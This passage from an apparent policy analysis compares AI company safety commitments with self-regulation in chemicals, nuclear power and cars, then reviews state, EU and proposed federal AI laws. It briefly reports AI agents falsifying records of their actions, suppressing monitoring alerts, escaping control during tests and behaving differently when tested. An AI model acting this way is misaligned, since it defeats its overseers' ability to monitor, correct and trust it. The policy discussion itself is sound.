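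Anthropic's rules fall well short of this. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, but does not need its consent. Anthropic has to publish the new version only by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice that a promise is being dropped.

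## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

AI companies have made public safety promises only since 2023, but chemical companies, nuclear plant operators and carmakers have made them for much longer. Only some of their programmes penalised companies that fell short. The industries also differed in how willingly companies shared what they knew about safety.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

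In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

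The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes didn't set targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year and didn't need outside verification. The association could revoke a company's membership, but it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was partly responsible for the weak enforcement, because it often restricts how competitors may punish each other.

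King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. Since 1987, American law has required larger plants to report their emissions of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, until 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size making similar products.

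Companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than expected at the start, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where companies' annual changes typically varied by about 0.4. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, although that method can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership helped, but their results don't prove that it slowed improvement.

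The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. The compulsory emissions reports may also have put pressure on every company.

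King and Lenox attribute the members' poor results to the lack of penalties. A company with a bad record had the most to gain from a respectable label and could keep it while doing very little. Lenox (2004) adds in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others.

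Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. They may also have improved in ways that emissions don't measure, such as preventing accidents. But the industry itself later moved towards outside checks. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the findings by saying the industry had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

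### Nuclear power: inspections with a regulator behind them

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel set up by President Carter recommended that the industry create its own safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect plants. It also collects reports of failures and near misses and shares the lessons confidentially with other plants.

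Membership in INPO is voluntary in theory, but the blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of the government's own inspectors, writes that a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Operators also have a direct financial interest in each other's safety, because the Price-Anderson Act makes them share the cost of a very large accident. If 50 operators split a $5 billion claim equally, for example, each would pay $100 million, even if the accident happened at another operator's plant.

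INPO's final threat against an operator is to involve the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its private assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspection and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. INPO can therefore keep most of what it learns confidential and still have a way to deal with an operator that ignores it.

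In *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known account of INPO, Rees considers it a surprising success. Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear power with finance, also credit INPO's thorough monitoring and strong incentives. But the evidence is weaker than this praise suggests, because researchers had no large group of non-members to compare with INPO's members, whereas King and Lenox had one for the chemical industry. The NRC was also considering stricter regulation in the early 1980s, according to the National Academies, so operators had reason to improve even without INPO.

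INPO also had an unusual advantage, because regulation limited competition between operators. A utility was unlikely to lose customers by telling another how one of its valves had failed. More competition might have changed this. A study published by the NRC examined how deregulation affected safety in American aviation, American railways and British nuclear power. It found that competition could be compatible with a reasonable safety record, but that there was some harm to safety in all three industries.

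James Ellis, a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), doubted that other industries could copy it. In the subtitle of *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), he asks why it works and "why can't it be replicated?" After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the co-chairman of a presidential commission suggested a body like INPO for offshore drilling, but in addition to strong federal regulation.

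### Car brakes: a modest promise that companies kept

In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised to fit automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if a driver fails to react to an imminent crash. They agreed to put it on at least 95% of their lighter vehicles by 2023 and to include heavier ones by 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, arranged the pledge with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

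All 20 automakers kept the autobrake pledge. Four were far behind a year before the first deadline but caught up in time. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) shows that General Motors went from 73% of its lighter vehicles to 98% in that year, and Porsche from 70% to 96%. Jaguar Land Rover and Maserati made similar jumps. The timing suggests that the deadline influenced them, especially as IIHS published each company's percentage.

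A comparison with electronic stability control and better rear visibility also suggests that the pledge made a difference. NHTSA had previously encouraged both features through its consumer ratings, and only about 70% of vehicles had them during that time. Automatic braking, which was covered by both the ratings and the pledge, reached about 90% of new light vehicles in 2022. Differences in the technologies' cost or popularity may explain part of the gap.

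But the companies' promise was fairly easy to keep. A system qualified if it could slow a car by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, so a car travelling at 25 mph could still hit the one in front at 15 mph. A company could also meet the 95% target without equipping any of its heavy pickups and vans, if they were a small enough share of its fleet. In 2023 General Motors already met the target for its whole fleet, although only 6% of its heavier vehicles had the system.

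NHTSA decided that the voluntary pledge on automatic emergency braking was not enough, and a 2021 law required it to write a rule in any case. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) explains that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen in crashes above 25 mph, which the pledge did not cover. It describes voluntary measures as a supplement to NHTSA's standards rather than a substitute.

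| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Slow down somewhat in tests at up to 25 mph | Avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | Covered, in daylight and in the dark |
| Share of new vehicles | 95% | All |
| Main deadline | 2023, or 2026 with heavier vehicles included | 2029, which NHTSA has proposed moving to 2031 |

NHTSA estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives a year. The agency was particularly unsure that the market would protect pedestrians, because they benefit from the system but don't buy the car.

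Carmakers that had kept the pledge resisted the stricter rule. Toyota and Volkswagen were among those that asked NHTSA to reconsider it (NHTSA, 2025), and in January 2025 the industry's trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), asked a federal court to review it. In November 2026 the agency proposed the two-year delay. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that current systems still struggle at high speeds and in poor light. Safety campaigners quoted in Perez's (2026) *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

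Eight days after NHTSA proposed the delay, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced that carmakers had met the last part of their voluntary pledge, years before the law would require anything. IIHS had encouraged them to go further by tightening its own safety ratings. Many current systems perform much better than the pledge required, and most can detect pedestrians. Public ratings can therefore get companies to protect people other than their customers, although not every company has to take part.

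### Self-driving cars: safety data as a competitive edge

Companies that develop self-driving cars need records of crashes and near misses because their systems can learn things from these rare events that they can't learn from ordinary driving. Sharing these records could help rivals avoid the same accidents, but few companies share more than the law requires.

Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed twelve people who work with crash data at self-driving car companies. The interviewees generally considered safety knowledge private and thought it gave their companies an advantage over competitors. They also said companies can't easily separate the data from their other secrets, because a record of a near miss can reveal how a company's software sees the road and which situations its engineers are working on. Preparing the records takes so much work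 that sharing them can cause disputes even between teams in the same company.

Twelve interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and the interviewees may not have decided what their companies shared. But they worked with the data every day, so their accounts are better evidence of motive than an outsider's guess.

Compulsory reporting has not solved the problem, because it requires too little information. Sandhaus and colleagues found that official reports often leave out the exact time of a crash, the car's speed and its detailed movements. The datasets that companies publish voluntarily mostly show everyday driving. A company can therefore comply with the law and publish a lot of data without helping its rivals much.

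Self-driving car companies and nuclear operators both learn from near misses, but they treat them very differently, probably in part because self-driving car companies are competing for the same future customers. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest separating the information the public needs from the information companies want to protect. For example, companies could add dangerous road situations to a shared simulator without revealing how their own software handles them.

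### When a promise is more than symbolic

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that had committed to police their own compliance with air pollution law. Plants were more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment, and if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Plants with a history of breaking the rules were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

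King has since argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. This and the finding about explicit threats can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A company that makes a promise only to escape punishment may lose interest once the threat has passed, while regular inspections of the whole industry give it a lasting reason to keep the promise. King adds that the better programmes also have impartial checks and forums where members can discuss and change the rules.

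Five conditions help to explain the results in these industries. The table leaves out self-driving cars, because their makers had no comparable programme.

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Braking pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common reputation | Yes | Yes, and shared liability | Weak |
| Few companies | No, about 180 members and many outsiders | Yes | Yes, 20 with almost the whole market |
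| Agreed measures of safety | Not in the codes | Yes, through inspections | Yes, a simple braking test |
| Power to expel | Never used for poor performance | Yes, with insurance at stake | No, only bad publicity |
| Credible regulator | Not behind the codes | Yes | Yes, able to write its own rule |
| Result | No sign of faster improvement by members | Praised, but hard to separate from regulation | Kept, but at a low standard |

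A programme doesn't need all five conditions to succeed. The braking pledge succeeded with little common reputation and no power to expel anyone, probably because the promise was clear, fairly cheap to keep and easy to check. Responsible Care had the common reputation but lacked most of the other conditions.

### How frontier AI compares

Frontier developers partly share a reputation. Nash found that trade associations imposed environmental codes in industries the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy, and a serious AI accident could make people distrust every developer. But AI companies also compete to look safer than each other. Anthropic's shares rose when it paused a release, so a careful company may gain from its rivals' bad reputation. AI companies also don't share liability as nuclear operators do.

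A shared reputation can also lead a trade association to protect its members by improving the industry's image instead of its conduct. King and Lenox point out that a fishing community suffers directly if it catches too many fish, while chemical companies suffered from pollution mainly when the public blamed them for it. Improving only the image would be easier in AI, where outsiders have nothing as thorough as the chemical emissions reports.

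There are few enough leading AI developers for them to cooperate. But a pledge by the members of the Frontier Model Forum would leave out SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers, whereas the carmakers' pledge covered almost every new car in the United States.

The lack of agreed measures is a bigger problem. Anyone with a test track can check whether a car slows by 10 mph, and regulators can measure pounds of arsenic. AI companies define their own danger thresholds and keep rewording them, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Companies could still agree on simpler commitments, such as publishing a safety report before each release or running a filter on every conversation about biology. The braking pledge suggests that they might keep such promises but would set the standard low.

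An AI company would currently lose little if it were expelled from the forum, because no rule makes membership a condition of insurance or of access to customers. The expected loss from breaking a promise, L in the earlier formula, was close to zero for members of Responsible Care, but a nuclear operator that lost its insurance could lose the use of its plant. An AI industry body would need to be able to withhold something of similar value, such as insurance or access to computing power.

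Governments have some power over AI companies, as the Trump administration showed when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. But the United States has no regulator that routinely inspects AI companies as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects reactors, so an industry body that found a dangerous developer would have no obvious equivalent to report it to.

### Where the comparison breaks down

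Competition is probably the largest difference between AI and nuclear power. Nuclear operators mostly lacked the commercial reasons that AI companies have to withhold safety research. In this respect, AI companies are more like self-driving car companies. An AI version of INPO might get developers to share warnings about failures fairly easily, but have much more trouble getting them to share methods that improve their products.

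AI also changes much faster than reactor technology. An experienced operator can inspect another company's reactor because the equipment stays much the same for years. AI inspectors would have to assess models that can become outdated within months, and many of the people with the right experience work for competing companies.

Researchers would also find it harder to tell whether an AI programme was working. King and Lenox could compare thousands of plants because chemical pollution happens every day and the law required companies to report it. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and the worst feared accidents would be rare, so an industry body could go ten years without one either because its rules worked or because its members were lucky.

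Both Responsible Care and INPO followed disasters that had already turned the public against their industries. AI has had nothing on the scale of Bhopal, and the break-in at Hugging Face did far less damage. AI developers may therefore feel less pressure to accept strict rules from each other. If they wait for an AI disaster before accepting such rules, the harm may be much harder to contain than the harm from an accident at one plant, since a dangerous model can be copied.

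Carmakers needed years to put new brakes into their vehicles, and older cars stayed on the road without them. But an AI company that runs its models on its own servers can add a safeguard for all its users at once, so an agreement between developers could take effect within weeks. The safeguard wouldn't reach models that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't force anyone to update their copy.

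## What binding law adds and what it leaves private

California, New York and Illinois have made safety frameworks compulsory for the largest AI developers. California acted first. Its legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that some reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public. New York and Illinois then copied most of California's text. The European Union instead set general duties in its AI Act and explains how to meet them in a Code of Practice.

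*California SB 53* (2025) applies mainly to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A cluster of 30,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would take about three months to do that many. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

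Such a company must publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, safeguards, use of outside testers and internal use of unreleased models. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that negotiators removed independent audits and whistleblower protections and reduced the fines. Illinois became the first state to require such audits when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the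 Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| What they publish | Framework; risk summaries for new models | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Under the Code, summaries where needed to manage the risk |
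| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Who sees unpublished material | The state gets summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same; an auditor sees unredacted documents | The EU's AI Office gets frameworks and model reports, and can demand more |
| What they may redact | Trade secrets; details affecting security or public safety | Same | Same | Sensitive commercial and security details in public summaries |
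| Independent checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

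Law covers leading developers much more completely than voluntary commitments do. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes practically every major developer in the world. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard. A company can't avoid them by declining to sign, as it could with the White House commitments.

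A dangerous model can still fall below the thresholds. A developer with $400 million in revenue only has to publish basic facts about a new frontier model and report serious incidents, however dangerous the model is. A developer that uses fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, perhaps because its model trains on a larger model's answers, has no duties under the state laws. Crowell & Moring cites projections that the number of models above the compute threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but these projections are little evidence of whether the threshold is in the right place.

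### Companies still set their own standards

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" danger thresholds and safeguards, but it does not set a threshold, choose a safeguard or define when a model is too dangerous to release. A company could comply by writing a lenient framework and following it exactly. Illinois's auditors will not change this, because they will check whether companies meet "their own standards", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. New York asks companies to describe their practices "in detail", and its new office might use its rule-making power to require more specific frameworks.

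The fines matter less than they seem to, because a company can change its framework instead of breaking it. In the earlier example, breaking a promise cost a company $5 million and rewriting it cost only $2 million. A $1 million fine raises the cost of breaking the promise to $6 million but doesn't affect the cost of rewriting it, so the company still rewrites it. Under all three state laws, the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval, and the justification can be as incomplete as companies' explanations have been so far.

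These laws may encourage companies to make vaguer commitments. A company that promises to stop training at a certain threshold now risks a fine if it carries on, while one that promises only to "consider" stopping risks almost nothing. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk partly makes up for this, since it applies however loosely a company words its framework, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

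A fine of $1 million is also small for these companies. It is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, and a safeguard that uses 5% of a large developer's computing could cost a hundred times as much as the fine. A public lawsuit would probably hurt more. The European maximum is much harder to ignore, at 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

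The EU's AI Act also requires more than the American state laws. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so following a weak framework is not enough. The European Commission can test a model itself and order a company to restrict it or take it off the market. But signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies that sign still define their own risk levels and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The Commission can reject that explanation, which no American state can do under these laws.

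### What the laws keep private

A company that publishes a document under SB 53 may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. No official has to approve the redactions. In 2025, Anthropic showed METR everything it had removed from a report, which is more than California law now requires.

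Each large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risk from its internal models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter, because the state has to agree to any other schedule. Both states therefore learn something about models the public has never seen. But a summary can leave out results that would make an expert doubt the conclusion, and neither law gives officials a routine right to the full assessment.

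Rival developers learn even less. California may pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering the risk to trade secrets. It will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027. If one company discovers that its agents can switch off a monitoring system that its rivals also use, the law does not require anyone to warn those rivals. The three states' laws do much more to inform governments than to spread safety knowledge through the industry, and none of them requires a company to share a safety method.

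The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. All three states use the same four categories:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

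It is unclear whether OpenAI would have to report another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. That attack caused no known injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The fourth category might apply, because some agents falsified records of their actions. But that category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, and lawyers could dispute whether it was designed to provoke deception.

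Illinois gives a private auditor more access than it gives the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, lets the auditor read every unredacted document it reasonably needs, though the company may require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes or copies. The auditor then reports any significant departures from the law, but any report officials receive is redacted, even if they ask for more. Under the final law, too, the company sends the state a redacted copy. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

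Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from transparency to verification, which is fair as far as compliance goes. An auditor could have discovered that Anthropic's weapons filters were off for contractors, if the framework required them to be on, but could not have objected that the framework was too weak.

Employees may be a better source of information. California forbids developers to prevent staff who manage the risk of serious incidents from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law, and forbids punishing them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates. Illinois has similar rules. Staff covered by these rules can therefore tell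 the state about such a danger or breach even if a summary left it out, and a confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop them.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports two legal grounds, and neither was written for AI. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against interference with rights that a whole community shares.

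The state argues that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company also pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

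The suit shows that a voluntary commitment can have legal consequences even without an AI law to enforce it. A company that advertises its caution to customers and then acts recklessly may have deceived them. But the state has to prove the deception in court, after the harm is done, and a company that promised less would be harder to sue.

The case is the clearest example so far of what a legal right to check adds. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Some of the others may have been trivial, and a plaintiff naturally presents the figures in the worst light. But the state subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, and within seven weeks it had a total that nobody could have worked out from OpenAI's published reports.

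Bonta also used OpenAI's publications against it, including its disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other companies may conclude that publishing frank reports puts them at legal risk. That would be a real drawback of the case, although the state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little.

The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. California wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. California is also seeking profits from the alleged violations and court orders to change OpenAI's practices, which could matter more than the penalties. OpenAI may still win, and even a quick case could last longer than the models it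 concerns remain useful.

### Voluntary access backed by export controls

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order for a voluntary system that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Crowell & Moring note that it leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are covered. The order does not define them by the computing used to train them.

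On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. This made the arrangement look much less voluntary. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

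This episode weakens the claim that governments always move too slowly, because officials took two products off the market within days, using a law meant for something else. But a company that wants to comply needs to know what standard its model has to meet, and the public needs to know whether officials apply that standard evenly. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that the administration would not release details of the framework, which leaves the government's own safety process as private as the companies'.

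An executive order is also easy to change. The next president could drop the system, and the present one could waive it for a company he favours. The White House accord of September is voluntary too, so neither arrangement gives Congress or the courts much to enforce.

### The bills in Congress

Congress spent much of 2026 debating whether federal law should replace the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The original FRONTIER Act followed in July. Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of rules that vary by state,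 according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

By December the main proposals had changed direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

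| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, tested before internal or public use |
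| Limits on the pace of AI development | None | None | The government could require them |

The SAFE AI Act would do most of what the state laws leave undone. Officials, rather than the company, would set the safety standard and would test models that a company planned to use only internally. Because the evaluators would work inside the companies, they would depend less on redacted reports. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so OpenAI might have had to compensate Hugging Face. The government could require companies to keep their models' capability growth within stated limits and to maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

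They identify timing as the draft act's weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. By comparison, OpenAI released one frontier model, cancelled another and began releasing a third in about three months of 2026. The draft also has only one Republican sponsor, and its supporters will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January.

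Unlike the state laws, none of the three proposals would simply turn a company's framework into law. But Hashim and colleagues describe no duty to share safety methods with rivals, so even the strongest proposal might leave those methods private. A strict standard could still spread them indirectly, because a company that failed to meet it would have to develop a safeguard, buy one or persuade a rival to share one.

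### The case against regulating now

People can oppose regulation without trusting AI companies if they believe officials would do worse, and there are good reasons to believe that.

Officials know less than developers do. Even Anthropic's researchers, who had all the data, struggled to say whether their models had crossed the threshold for automated research. An official with less information and a power of veto can approve a dangerous model, which gives it a government endorsement, or block a safe one, which deprives people of its benefits. An official who will be blamed for a disaster but not for a delay has a reason to block too many models.

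The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a rule requiring tests before release binds only to the extent that the testing agency has the staff and tools to keep up. It also notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, few enough for government-run testing to be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Suppose each laboratory releases six models a year and each test takes a team six weeks. Testing those 30 models would take 180 team-weeks, so the agency would need at least four teams, and more if it also tested internal models. The government could afford this, but it would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

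Rules also go out of date. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that favours independent verifiers, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the technology "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He supports the FRONTIER Act, so his point counts against fixed technical rules more than against legislation. To address this, California has its Department of Technology review the law's main definitions every year and recommend changes, which only the legislature can make.

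David Sacks objects that large companies will use regulation to shut out small ones. His objection rests partly on the fact that a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A cost of $5 million a year is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but only 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. The state laws avoid much of this problem by exempting smaller companies from the expensive duties. They are more exposed to a different kind of capture, because California based its law on frameworks that leading developers wrote, so those developers had influenced its contents before any lobbying began.

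A national law also can't control everything people in the country can download. California can sue a Chinese developer, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States. Once people have copied a model's weights, a court order won't retrieve the copies. If strict rules slow American companies while foreign ones continue, the most dangerous models may eventually come from places where American law has no force. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that worries about overregulation and its chilling effect on AI development led the federal government to oppose state laws on frontier AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has long preferred to apply existing law to actual harms, which is roughly what California is doing with OpenAI.

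### How supporters reply

Supporters can concede most of this and still want a law. Officials know less partly because companies don't have to tell them, as the subpoena to OpenAI showed. Their lack of knowledge is a strong reason not to let them design safeguards, but a weak reason to deny them the test results. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, made a similar distinction about speed in *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023), for the Brookings Institution. He accepted that old-fashioned detailed rules would not suit AI, but called for a more agile regulator.

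The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, has supported binding law. Its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits and banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public false confidence, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same weakness but requires much less of developers.

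Amodei's plan of November 2026 goes well beyond SB 53. He wants compulsory risk assessments and outside tests, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Officials would need fairly little technical judgment to enforce the wait, because they would mostly check dates, but they would still have to decide which models count as much stronger.

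Sacks is right that Anthropic could more easily afford to comply with these rules than a small competitor could. But the rules would also burden Anthropic, since a 90-day wait would slow a company that releases models every few months. A rule can benefit a large company and still make the public safer, so a better test is whether it would constrain those who proposed it. The plan would replace several of Anthropic's voluntary promises with duties that the company could not rewrite.

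The foreign objection is the hardest to answer with national law alone, but for now American companies build most of the leading models, so a federal law would cover much of the immediate danger. Schiff (2026) gives a more general reply in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, saying that Congress has already seen with social media what happens when it leaves technology companies to regulate themselves. The comparison is imperfect, because leading AI companies are asking for at least some regulation, but it is a fair warning against assuming that a better moment will come.

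### Voluntary practice as a trial for law

Some people think voluntary commitments and law can work together, with companies trying out a safety practice before governments require it. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, took this view of the Seoul commitments in 2024, and SB 53 closely followed that sequence. CSIS sees signs of a wider consensus on publishing and implementing frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state laws.

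A trial can keep a legislature from writing a mistake into law, such as the three-month interval between assessments that Anthropic later lengthened. But lawmakers can learn from a trial only if they see the results. They know that Anthropic found its 2025 safeguards affordable, for example, but not what the safeguards cost. They don't know which methods OpenAI tried and abandoned, or how often its rivals' agents have escaped from tests. Companies that keep such results private can continue to say it is too early to legislate, and legislators will struggle to contradict them.

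A trial also tends to produce laws that companies have already shown they can tolerate. Frameworks became compulsory fairly easily because the leading developers already had them. Anthropic's promise to pause would have been much harder to keep. It never became law, and Anthropic dropped it five months after California passed SB 53.

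## Industry-run audits and standards bodies

Without any law requiring it, AI companies can have their promises checked by each hiring an auditor or by setting up a joint body that writes rules and tests every member's models. Either arrangement could let an independent person see proprietary safety research without making it public. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies promised to use auditors. Several AI executives also want a joint body.

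### The White House accord

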